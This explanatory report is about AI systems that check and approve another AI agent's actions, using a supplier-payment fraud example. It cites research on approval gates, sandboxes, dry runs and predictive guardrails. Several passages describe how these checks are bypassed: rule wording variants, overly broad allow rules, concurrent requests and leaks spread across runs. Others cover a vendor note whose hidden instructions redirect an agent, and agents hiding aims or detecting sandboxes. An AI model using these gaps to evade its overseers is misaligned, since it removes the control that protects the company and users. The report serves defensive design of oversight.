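# AI Systems as Checkers That Simulate and Approve Another System's Actions

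## What a checking deputy does

A checking deputy is an AI system with the authority to withhold approval from another AI system's actions. The other system, the *executive*, decides what to do and does it with little human involvement. Before the executive takes a consequential action, the deputy examines the proposal, predicts what would happen, and gives a *verdict*: approve, block, or pass the decision to someone else. Commercial AI reviewers already do a version of this job, and people have done it for much longer in places such as banks and missile silos. The broader term *checker* covers any AI model, person or fixed-rule program that approves or blocks what another party proposes.

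### One payment, from proposal to record

Suppose a company lets an AI finance executive pay its suppliers. An invoice for 400,000 euros arrives from a longtime supplier. A few days earlier, an email apparently from the same supplier had announced a new bank account. The executive matches the invoice to a purchase order, enters the new account number and proposes to pay.

The email may be honest, since suppliers do change banks, or it may come from a thief. *This Ontario small business lost $36,000 in an email scam* (Foran, 2026) describes how Abtron Electric and Automation lost the money to this kind of fraud, in which criminals pose as a business contact and try to redirect payments to themselves. The wider category, business email compromise, cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), more than any other type of crime on its list except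 investment fraud.

Instead of sending the money itself, the executive writes a payment order (payee, account, amount, date). The company's software holds that order at an *approval gate*, the point at which a proposed action waits until a checker has decided. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds AI models when they act through tools, describes such gates as common in deployed systems. In the review, a human operator gives the confirmation, a role the deputy fills here. The gate is only as effective as the restrictions around it, because an executive that also holds the password to the company's online banking can send the money without approval.

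Next the deputy works out what would change if the order ran. The company's balance would fall by 400,000 euros, and the money would go to an account the company has never paid before. The ledger would show the invoice as settled, so nobody would look at it again until the real supplier complained. If the money went as a fast payment, the company could not call it back. *Safety and efficiency through payment pre-validation* (Chamberlain, Ismail and colleagues, 2025) points out that such payments are irrevocable once processed.

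Whether this is a routine payment or a theft depends on who owns the new account, which the payment order does not show. To find out, the deputy needs *evidence sources*, separate records against which it can check the action. The invoice and the email may not count as two sources, since one thief could have written both. The company's vendor register is better because it holds the old account number and a phone number from before the change. The bank offers another source. Since 9 October 2025, payment providers in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account details before a credit transfer, free of charge to the payer. Such services typically answer within a few seconds, often with "match", "close match" or "no match".

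Chamberlain and colleagues report that certain kinds of fraud loss in the United Kingdom have fallen by 20 to 40% since banks there introduced the check. They also concede that there is little comprehensive data and that the check is not enough on its own to fight fraud. A match ties a name to an account but does not show that the supplier asked for the change. If the email had said that a parent company now collects all payments, the executive would have entered the parent company's name, and the bank could have reported a match on the thief's account.

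Suppose the answer is "close match". Blocking the payment might leave an honest supplier unpaid, and approving it would risk 400,000 euros on the assumption that the spelling difference is harmless. The deputy therefore chooses *escalation*: it passes the decision and its reasons to a higher authority, in this case the company's treasurer. The treasurer phones the supplier on the number in the vendor register, not the one in the email. If the supplier confirms the change, the treasurer releases the order and the executive sends it unchanged. Any edit to the account or the amount makes a new proposal, which goes back to the gate. If the supplier has never heard of the change, the treasurer blocks the order, and the company has lost only the afternoon the check took.

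Either way, the software keeps a record of the proposal, the evidence, the prediction, the verdict and the outcome. Zhou and colleagues describe execution traces that link each action to its cause, whose uses include debugging, compliance audits and the study of incidents. The record is also needed to count the bad payments a deputy approved and to compare its predictions with what happened.

### Why the proposer should not also approve

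The division of labour in this example comes from the theory of the firm. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) asked how organisations survive when the people who run them spend other people's money. They divided a decision into four steps, which fit the invoice as follows.

| Step | What it involves | In the invoice case | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Generating proposals for the use of resources | Drafting the payment order | Executive |
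| Ratification | Choosing which proposals to implement | Giving the verdict at the gate | Checking deputy, or the treasurer after escalation |
| Implementation | Executing the ratified decisions | Sending the money | Executive |
| Monitoring | Measuring the performance of those who decide, and rewarding it | Auditing the record; restricting or replacing the executive | Mostly people |

Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as *decision management* because the same party usually does both. They group ratification and monitoring as *decision control*. A checking deputy handles ratification and leaves monitoring to someone else.

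Their argument for keeping management and control apart starts with who bears the loss from a bad decision. In any organisation, some group owns whatever remains after everyone else has received their agreed payments. Economists call this group the residual claimants, and in a large corporation they are the shareholders. A manager who is not a residual claimant bears little of the cost of a bad decision, and so has less reason to avoid one. Contracts cannot fully solve this problem, because writing and enforcing them costs money.

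That leaves two remedies. An organisation can make its decision-makers the owners, as family firms and small partnerships do. This works, but the firm must then choose managers for their wealth and appetite for risk as well as their skill, and owners who have all their money in one business tend to avoid worthwhile but risky investments. Or the organisation can separate the steps, so that no individual has exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision. A footnote in the paper gives an example from bookkeeping, where auditors recommend that whoever bills customers should not also receive or record their payments.

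The ownership remedy cannot work for an AI executive, because it has no wealth to lose. If the 400,000 euros go to a thief, the company bears the loss and should not count on its bank to share it. Chamberlain and colleagues cite figures for the European Economic Area in which end users bore 86% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in the first half of 2023. On Fama and Jensen's reasoning, the case for separation is stronger for an AI executive than for a salaried manager, who can at least lose a job and a reputation. Training may make the executive careful with the company's money, but the company still needs a check on whether the training worked.

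The theory supports the deputy less firmly in other respects. Fama and Jensen argue that because large corporations, big professional partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits all separate the steps and have survived, the benefits of separation must outweigh its drawbacks. That is decent evidence that ratification is useful, but it does not show how many bad proposals a ratifier stops. Their explanation of why boards of directors do the job properly also depends on career motives, which a deputy does not have. Outside directors want a reputation as experts in decision control and would damage it by colluding with managers.

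Fama and Jensen give a large role to *specific information*, detailed knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another. When one or a few people hold all of it, as in many small firms, they think it efficient to let those people both manage and control. A deputy that sees only the payment order knows too little to ratify it well. But if it learns about the supplier only from the executive's summary, it may repeat the executive's mistake.

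### People who already do this job

The closest human precedent is the maker and checker in banking. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), an article for Citi's business customers, defines the maker as the person who creates a payment request and the checker as the second person who reviews and approves it. The article lists four things the checker can catch, and each has a counterpart in an AI executive. The maker may fall for a scam, as the executive may believe the email. A criminal may have stolen the maker's login, as an attacker may have hijacked the executive. The maker may mistype an account number, and so may the executive. The maker may also be the thief, which corresponds to an executive that pursues aims the company does not share.

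Kayhan also says that a company can choose which types and sizes of transaction need a second approval, and that it should nominate at least three possible checkers in case one is ill or on holiday. The article promotes a service that Citi offers its customers, and it contains no figures on how often checkers catch anything. The bank supervisors on the Basel Committee do treat sound internal controls in general as essential to prudent banking, in their *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998), which is still current.

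Nuclear forces use a stricter version. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out a "two-person concept" to keep anyone acting alone from making a mistake with a nuclear weapon or handling it in a way the rules forbid. Both members of the team must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. Opportunity alone counts as a violation, so if one person alone in a restricted zone could have tampered with a weapon, someone must report it, whether or not anything happened. By that standard, an executive that can reach the bank without passing the gate already violates the rule, even if it has never done so.

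The same instruction has an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten people or the security of the weapon. Approval gates need a similar exception, because waiting for a verdict can do harm.

The monitoring pilot in an airliner also checks someone else's actions, but does not approve each movement of the controls in advance. Under the FAA's *AC 120-71B* (2017), the US aviation regulator's guidance on cockpit procedure, one pilot flies while the other watches the flight path and calls out deviations ("1-dot high", for an aircraft slightly above its glide path) for the flying pilot to correct. Airline procedures may let the monitoring pilot take control after two unanswered challenges. This arrangement suits an aircraft on approach, where a small deviation leaves time for a correction and pausing for approval would make no sense, but it suits a bank transfer badly if the transfer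 can't be reversed. The FAA also warns that people struggle to watch continuously for errors that rarely occur, and that boredom and complacency cause lapses even when the workload is low.

### Before the action or after it

Engineers describe these positions as in or on the loop. With a *human in the loop*, the process stops until a person gives an input or approval. With a *human on the loop*, the process runs by itself, usually within fixed limits, while a person watches and can step in. A treasurer who must sign every payment is in the loop, and one who watches payments go out and can halt the executive is on it. *AI-in-the-loop* has no settled meaning, but from here on it means that the process waits for an AI system's verdict. The same payment process can have the deputy in the loop for every large payment and the treasurer in the loop only for those that the deputy escalates.

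Having a checker in the loop does not guarantee effective oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, note that some automated systems include a person only to tick a box and provide no way to act on that person's judgement. They call this "a veneer of human oversight". The wording matters because legal texts, including the EU's AI Act, rely on the term "human oversight" without defining it precisely.

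Manheim and Homewood distinguish *control* from *oversight*, two words that people often use interchangeably. Control covers operational measures that act before or during an event to prevent a failure. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, and it finds failures, repairs them, or gives people reasons to avoid the next one. Oversight that aims to prevent harm still needs some control to act through, because noticing a problem does not stop it. A monthly audit that finds the 400,000 euro payment is oversight, and it sometimes comes early enough for a bank to reverse the transfer. If the payment is irrevocable, the audit can do little more than help the company avoid the next loss.

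By this definition, a deputy at an approval gate exercises control. The boundary depends on what one counts as the system, as Manheim and Homewood show with a factory line and its quality inspector. If the system is only the machinery, the inspector is an outsider who catches faulty products after the fact, but if it is the whole factory, the inspector is part of how the factory controls its output. They leave the choice to management but insist on a clear statement of how the supervision works. For the invoice, the wider definition of the system is better because the harm begins when the money leaves the company, not when the executive drafts an order.

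Manheim and Homewood argue that control depends on either clearly defined limits or immediate human judgement about what to allow. A company could set a limit, say no payment above 50,000 euros to an account that has been in the register for less than thirty days, and a simple program could enforce it. But the program would also block large payments to honest suppliers who had just changed banks. The treasurer can tell the honest cases from the fraudulent ones, but not for thousands of payments a day. A checking deputy is unusual because it relies on a machine to make the judgements that Manheim and Homewood leave to a person, and it works only if the machine can make them well.

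Whether an AI deputy is a useful check depends first on whether it can judge actions well enough. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful proposals it approves, and the *false-block rate* is the share of harmless proposals it blocks. Neither rate means much alone, because a deputy that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero but also stops harmless actions such as paying suppliers.

The value of the check also depends on whether the deputy can be independent of the executive. *Independence* means that the deputy is no more likely to misjudge the executive's mistakes than anyone else's. If an email fools both of them for the same reasons, the deputy's approval adds nothing to the executive's judgment.

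It is still unclear whether anyone can specify the role so that different organisations mean the same thing by it. At one company, "approved by AI" might mean that a deputy consulted the vendor register and the bank, and could stop the payment. At another, it might mean that a model skimmed the order and raised a flag that nobody had to read.

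## Which actions have to stop for approval

An AI finance executive spends little of its time paying 400,000 euro invoices. It also reads email, matches invoices to purchase orders, drafts payment orders and tells suppliers when to expect their money. If every action had to wait for approval, the company would lose most of the speed it wanted from the executive, and the checker would spend most of its time on trivial actions. The software at the approval gate therefore has to sort proposed actions before any checker looks at them.

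### Deny, allow, then review

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common order for applying approval rules. Deny rules come first and block certain actions unconditionally. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through without review. Anything that neither list covers goes to a human, or in this report's case to the checking deputy. Because review is the default, an action that the rule writers didn't anticipate also stops for approval.

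Some products add "ask" rules, which send particular actions to review, and their effect depends heavily on the order in which the product checks its rules. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. Docker, a maker of software tools, puts allow before ask in its agent product. Suppose a company allows all payments to registered suppliers and asks for review of any payment above 50,000 euros. A 400,000 euro payment to a registered supplier would stop for review under Anthropic's order but go out without review under Docker's, because the allow rule would match first.

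A fixed-rule program applies these rules, so the executive cannot persuade it to make an exception. But the program may match only the wording of an action, not its effect. Anthropic warns that a rule against "git push", a command that uploads code, does not catch the same command written as "git -C . push". A payment rule that names a payee has the same weakness if the thief's account can appear under a second name.

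To decide which list an action belongs on, Huang and Zhou ask whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. For the finance executive, the answers might look like this:

| Proposed action | Can the company undo it? | Damage if wrong | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to a purchase order | Yes | Small | Allow |
| Pay 200 euros to an account the company has used for years | Often not | Small | Allow, within a daily budget |
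| Replace a supplier's account number in the vendor register | Yes, until a payment uses it | Large | Review |
| Pay 400,000 euros to a new account | Not if it is a fast payment | Large | Review |
| Raise its own payment limit | Yes, but perhaps too late | Very large | Deny |

A change to the vendor register is the easiest of these actions to misjudge, because retyping the old account number takes only seconds. It needs approval because the damage from an action includes whatever the action makes possible later. The deputy uses the register as evidence, so an executive that could edit it freely could register a thief's account and then propose a payment to it.

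Huang and Zhou warn that a coarse classification blocks safe actions, while a very fine one becomes a burden to maintain.

### How few actions reach the reviewer

By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox* page, these limits also apply to any program Codex starts. Codex can work inside the sandbox without asking, but it has to request approval to do anything outside it. In Auto-review mode, a separate AI agent decides whether to approve each request.

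Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, show what happened to 10,000 actions inside the company:

| Stage | Actions | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Codex acts or asks to act | 10,000 | 100% |
| The action runs inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 | 92.8% |
| The action goes to the AI reviewer | 720 | 7.2% |
| The reviewer approves | 713 | 7.13% |
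| The reviewer denies | 7 | 0.07% |
| Codex continues by a safer route | 4 | 0.04% |
| Codex stops and asks the user | 3 | 0.03% |

Only three of the 720 requests interrupted a person, whereas all of them would have without the AI reviewer. In four cases, Codex took a safer route after a denial, which depended on the feedback it received. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex gets the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. Three denials in a row interrupt the work.

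Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and note that the ratios depend on the use and on how the company sets up the sandbox. The counts also don't measure how often the reviewer was right. No reviewer looked at the other 9,280 actions, so a model hiding its aims could do harm inside the sandbox without facing review. A finance department should expect different proportions, because its executive could draft orders and work on a copy of the ledger in a sandbox, but every payment has to leave the sandbox.

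### What makes a gate binding

A gate does little if the executive can go around it, or can use an approval for something the checker never saw.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design meant to stop an agent from bypassing approval. It is for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many servers, and it assumes an attacker already controls the agent. The agent has no network route to the system it manages and can only send requests to a gateway. Separate tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials. Rules inside the managed system also reject certain changes, even if the agent has a stolen key. In the invoice case, the payment software would hold the bank credentials, and the bank might refuse large transfers without a second signature. The paper reports no measurements of how well the design resists attack.

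EU payment law already has a version of the requirement that an approval cover one exact action. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, part of a 2018 EU regulation, includes a provision called "dynamic linking", which requires the code that authorises an electronic payment to be specific to the amount and the payee. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* notes that the code for a batch of payments is specific to the total and to the named payees. If a treasurer approves 400,000 euros to one payee, nobody can use that code to pay another.

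*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) applies the idea to agents in general. The program that carries out actions runs an action only if it has a signed permit. The permit contains a fingerprint computed from the action's details, the version of the rules in force and a fingerprint of the system's state at the time of the decision. The permit expires, and if any part of the approval process fails, the action does not run. In Fatmi's tests on a single computer, none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, and neither did any of 50,000 attempts under outdated rules. However, Fatmi also found that about 7 in 10,000 attempts in normal operation ran without a valid permit, and attributes this to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced on purpose.

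An approval with an expiry time can still be used twice before it expires. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) gives the example of an agent with one confirmation to transfer $500. If the bank's reply gets lost, the agent may try again, and poorly designed software may issue a second permit from the same confirmation. Making each permit single-use does not prevent this, because the second permit is new. The gate has to record that the confirmation itself has been used.

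### How users empty the gate

Even a binding gate does not stop actions that its own allow rules permit, and users have a reason to keep adding such rules because every approval request interrupts them. In Claude Code, one possible answer to a request is "Yes, and don't ask again". For shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), this answer saves a rule that also applies to later sessions on the same project.

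Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which has much the same effect because an interpreter runs whatever program the agent writes. The share of users with allow rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In addition, 62% had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

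Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making an AI reviewer the default, so it had an interest in making manual approval look bad. But Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

The finance department's version would look more reasonable. The treasurer, tired of approving the same supplier every month, might add a rule that always allows payments to that supplier. If the rule names the supplier but not the account, the 400,000 euros go to the thief's account without review.

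Anthropic's automatic mode sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code. It also has "hard denies", actions its reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a system called Progent, which lets changes that narrow an agent's permissions take effect automatically but requires separate approval for changes that widen them. That seems right, though the separate approval helps little if it comes from the same person who is tired of approval requests.

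### When harmless actions add up

An action can pass every rule the gate applies to it and still break company policy when combined with earlier actions. Suppose the gate allows payments of up to 50,000 euros to a new account, and company policy says that no new account may receive more than 100,000 euros in its first month. The executive pays three invoices of 40,000 euros each to one new account during that month. Each payment passes, but together they exceed the policy's limit by 20,000 euros. The gate can stop the third payment only if it has a record of the first two and a budget to compare the total with. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes tools of this kind, including one that checks whether an agent's calls stay within assigned budgets.

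A gate that remembers past actions can still fail when several actions are under way at once. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu (2026) give the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit. The gate checks both requests before either transfer happens and allows both because each fits the budget on its own, so the team spends 11 credits. Peng and Wu also tested 256 competing operations with a budget that had room for 50. A program that checked first and paid afterwards allowed about 79 on average, while their system allowed exactly 50.

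Slow verdicts make the problem worse, because other payments may use up the budget that made the 400,000 euros acceptable while the treasurer spends an afternoon phoning the supplier. The gate can check again at the moment of payment, but then it may block something the treasurer has just approved. Or it can reserve the money when the request arrives, which protects the approval but ties up funds for a payment that may never happen. Either way, Peng and Wu's guarantee holds only if every payment that draws on the budget goes through the gate, so it fails if a clerk pays even one invoice by hand on the bank's website.

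Some combinations of actions are forbidden for reasons unrelated to amounts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the checker knows where the file's contents came from.

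Hossain and colleagues address this with a monitor that tracks what each file came from, using the software's record of events rather than the agent's own account. If the record is incomplete, the monitor reports "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe. When the monitor could also stop actions, the share of test cases in which one agent carried out a forbidden action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The researchers also asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests. The volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 32.5% with a full log of earlier events, and 24.2% with a statement of the combined consequence. Most of the improvement came from showing the history at all, and the difference between the log and the statement was small enough to be chance. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% with the ordinary prompt to 85.8% with the statement.

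Some violations don't show up even in the complete history of one task. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers Tuesday in one week, but offers Thursday in another week that is identical except that one of the busy slots is a confidential interview. Each offer is allowed on its own, but the difference between them leaks information about why the user is busy.

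Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm catches none of these violations. The rule requires two runs with the same permitted information to lead to the same disclosure, so only a comparison of two runs can show a violation, and any alarm about a single run would be false. The monitor could block every message once the assistant has read something confidential, but it would also block many honest messages. In their tests, nine language models almost always approved the individual steps but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. Pandey and colleagues also surveyed six existing safeguards, none of which compares runs.

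### Letting the executive decide when to ask

Rules let the executive take some actions without approval, though it could still ask first. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies when it is safe to let the agent decide whether to ask. In the paper's model, a trained agent proposes an action at each step, then chooses to act ("play") or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee.

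| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
| Agent asks | The proposed action runs | The human side may keep the action, replace it or shut the system down |

In Overman and Bayati's game, the human can intervene only if the agent asks. They chose this restriction to isolate the agent's incentives, so the game is no substitute for a binding approval gate.

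Their main result concerns an agent that stops asking in some situation because acting alone suits it at least as well. Could that hurt the human? They assume that the long-run value of the game to each player splits into a shared part, Φ, and a private part that the player's own behaviour cannot change:

Agent's value = Φ + A, where A depends only on what the human does.

Human's value = Φ + H, where H depends only on what the agent does.

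When the agent switches from asking to acting, the human's behaviour and A both stay the same, so if the agent is no worse off, Φ cannot have fallen. The human's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in H. Overman and Bayati therefore add the *ask-burden assumption* that H does not fall when the agent asks less, which means that the human gets no benefit from being asked apart from the shared part. Under that assumption, neither Φ nor H falls, so more autonomy cannot hurt the human.

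The assumption fails if questions help the human in ways that Φ leaves out. A treasurer might learn about suppliers from the executive's questions and so spot later frauds. Suppose that when the executive stops asking, Φ rises by 2 and H falls by 5. The executive is then better off by 2 and the treasurer is worse off by 3.

The split into shared and private parts can fail as well. An executive rewarded for each settled invoice gains by paying the thief, but the company does not. Overman and Bayati show that when the two players' rewards are the same except for private differences of at most κ per step, the human's loss is at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one. With γ at 0.99 the bound is 400κ, so it can allow a large loss even when the differences are small.

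The simplest way to satisfy all the assumptions is to give both players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The theorem then becomes trivial, because whatever is good for the agent is by definition good for the human. A company can choose the reward it trains with, but it still has to find out whether the executive learned to pursue that reward.

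Overman and Bayati trained two language models with such a shared reward on simulated tasks, such as granting guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky points and only 3.9% of safe ones. However, a language model played the human. Asking an attentive overseer also always led to a safe result in these tasks, whereas a real overseer can respond and still make a mistake, as when a treasurer answers the phone but approves the wrong account.

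## Simulating an action before it runs

Once an action has stopped at the gate, the deputy has to work out what the action would do. One way is a *dry run*, which carries out the action in a copy of the system and records what changes. Another is to use a *world model*, which predicts how a situation will change after a given action. For the 400,000 euro invoice, a dry run would post the payment in a copy of the ledger with the connection to the bank switched off. A world model would take in the payment order, the supplier's emails and the company's rules, and might predict that the money will end up with a stranger.

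A dry run requires an accurate copy of the environment and a way to contain the action's effects. A world model only predicts what the action would do, so it requires neither and can cover actions that can't be rehearsed, but its predictions may be wrong.

### Running the action in a copy

A checker that reads only the text of an action can't always tell what the action will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes the command "make clean && make", which runs instructions stored in a project file. In one project those instructions delete only the build files, but in another they delete the source code and its history.

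Wu and colleagues built a system, Caper, that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper takes a snapshot of the isolated workspace, runs the command there with the network off, and withholds the output from the agent. It then condenses the record of the run into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and reads of secret files. A language model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves the command, the workspace keeps its new state. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

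To test this, the researchers wrote 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe twin, with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With the same language model as checker, the results depended on what it could see:

| What the checker saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
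|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction and observation both prevented most of the harm. They differed by four tasks, and each system ran each task only once, so that difference may be chance. The difference in false blocks is far too large to be chance. A checker that had only a prediction still blocked safe twins, while one that had observed the harmless result let them through.

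The dry run also caused little delay. The median verdict took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report, and the sandbox added half a second to each approved command.

One could instead let the command run and undo the damage later. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user has reviewed them. When Wu and colleagues tested it, the agent saw a summary of its changes after each command and could reverse them. It did so in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% still ended in harm. On a second set of tasks, which included leaks of passwords and keys, this method left slightly more harm than no approval at all, because nobody can recall a password once the agent has sent it. *Cordon* (2026), which proposes a related safeguard, points out that late checks have the advantage of more information about what happened.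 A dry run provides much of that information before any damage, as long as the effects stay inside the copy.

The copy also has to be complete. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that a sandbox's state includes both its files and the memory of its running programs, and that restoring only the files makes the two inconsistent. A finance sandbox would have the same problem if it restored the ledger but not the queue of pending payments.

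Even a complete copy shows only one run. A tool may behave differently at another time, and a hostile tool may detect the sandbox and wait. An attacker could also split the harm across several commands that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues concede that neither of their test sets includes an attacker who adapts to Caper in these ways.

### What the copy leaves out

Caper can record that a command tried to contact an outside address, but not what the recipient would have done next. In the invoice case, a dry run would catch an order that posts twice or overdraws the company's account, but not the theft, because a legitimate change of bank details and a fraudulent one would leave identical entries in the copied ledger.

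Other people's reactions are harder to copy, because they haven't happened yet. Trading firms have long had this problem. They usually test a strategy by replaying historical market data, but *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) notes that a replayed market does not respond to the strategy's own trades. Firms can instead test the strategy in an artificial market of simulated traders. In *ABIDES* (2019), a simulator of this type, a single large purchase moved the price, and larger purchases moved it more. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on how closely the simulated traders resemble real ones.

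Language models can now simulate the other people involved, though they seem to do better with crowds than with individuals. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), models reproduced several group-level patterns in how people revise their beliefs. The paper did not test individual answers and cautions that these may differ a lot. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) similarly reports that a simulation can match the overall outcome of an experiment without matching how each participant behaved. A company might use such a model to estimate how many of its suppliers would complain about late payment, but the estimate would not establish whether a particular supplier sent a particular email.

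### A robot that rehearsed its next move

Checkers that simulate each action are older than language-model agents. In 2014 the roboticist Alan Winfield and two colleagues in Bristol gave a small wheeled robot what they called a consequence engine. According to Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), the engine simulated about 30 possible next actions every half second, each covering about 70 centimetres of movement. It ran alongside the robot's controller and suppressed actions with bad predicted consequences, but did not steer the robot.

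The simulator had three parts: a model of the world, a model of the robot and others around it, and an exact copy of the robot's real controller (Winfield, 2025, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*). An AI deputy rarely has anything like that copy of the controller, so it can predict what a payment will do but has to guess what the executive will do afterwards.

In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014), a robot chose the action with the least unsafe outcome for a nearby human. If the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, it chose among the actions that were safe for itself. A second robot, standing in for the human, drove towards a virtual hole in the floor, and the first robot intercepted it in every run.

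Winfield's team then added a second "human". In 33 runs, the robot saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It had time to save one, but it often started towards one, detected the other and turned. The engine made a new decision every half second and nothing held the robot to a decision long enough to carry it out, so better forecasts alone would not have fixed the problem.

### The predictive check, step by step

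Most recent designs use a language model where Winfield used a physics simulator. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, write the check as two functions. The world model W makes a forecast:

r = W(x, a, P; h)

Here x is the situation and its history, a is the candidate action, P is the set of rules in force, and h is the *horizon*, which says how far ahead to look. The forecast r contains a yes-or-no judgement of risk, a list of the rules that would be broken, and an explanation. The gate G then turns the forecast into a decision:

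b = G(r)

where b either admits the action or sends it back. The invoice might go through the check like this:

1. The executive proposes to pay 400,000 euros to the new account.
2. The world model predicts that the payment would break the company's rule that someone must confirm new bank details by phone.
3. The gate blocks the payment, and the executive receives the explanation.
4. The executive proposes a different action, which is to ask the treasurer to phone the supplier.
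5. The world model makes a new forecast for the new proposal, and the gate admits it.

The loop ends when a proposal passes or the executive runs out of attempts.

The horizon h is measured in actions. A forecast at h = 1 covers the candidate action itself, and a forecast at h = 3 covers the third action in the sequence, counting the candidate as the first. Suppose the executive proposes to enter the new account number in the vendor register, then match the invoice, then pay. If the company forbids only unconfirmed payments, a forecast at h = 1 can correctly show no violation, but a forecast at h = 3 should show one.

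A gate can also use a numerical score. In Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, a fixed rule φ converts the set V of predicted violations into a risk score, and the gate admits an action only if the score does not exceed a threshold τ:

admit a if φ(V) ≤ τ

A low threshold blocks more harmless actions, and a high one misses more harmful ones.

Revision lets an honest executive find a safe route, but it also gives a mistaken executive more chances to have a harmful action approved. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a search for good actions tends to favour those whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a deputy misses 10% of harmful proposals and the executive submits five harmful versions of the same payment. If the deputy's errors were independent, the chance that at least one version passed would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Errors on near-identical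 payments are probably not independent, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 10% unless the deputy made the same mistake every time. This is a good reason to limit the number of attempts, as SafePred does.

### Advice the executive can ignore

The same forecast can reach the executive as advice. The executive then decides for itself whether to change the action:

a′ = π(x, a, r)

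where π stands for the executive's own way of choosing. Nothing prevents a′ from being the original action a.

Agents have made poor use of such advice. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a simulator they could consult before acting. In the tasks that involved acting, such as moving through a maze or pushing boxes, the simulator was an exact clone of the environment, so its predictions were correct. Yet most models, except the GPT-5 family, did worse on average with the simulator than without it. Some agents consulted it in fewer than 1% of cases. Qian and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the agents' difficulty in deciding when to simulate and how to interpret the result.

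Those models are now old, but Zhao and colleagues found that newer ones also tend not to consult the predictor. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra consulted it in a quarter of digital tasks and in none of the household tasks. In the digital tasks, the four models changed their action about nine times in ten after receiving advice, yet the share of recorded corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%.

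Optional advice has a further weakness in a case like the invoice. An executive that believes the email sees no reason to ask.

### The evidence in favour of prediction

Chen and colleagues built SafePred for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In their motivating example, an agent changes the system's version of Python, a programming language, to get one project running. The project works, but other software that relied on the old version breaks later. A checker that looks only at the current step would probably approve the change.

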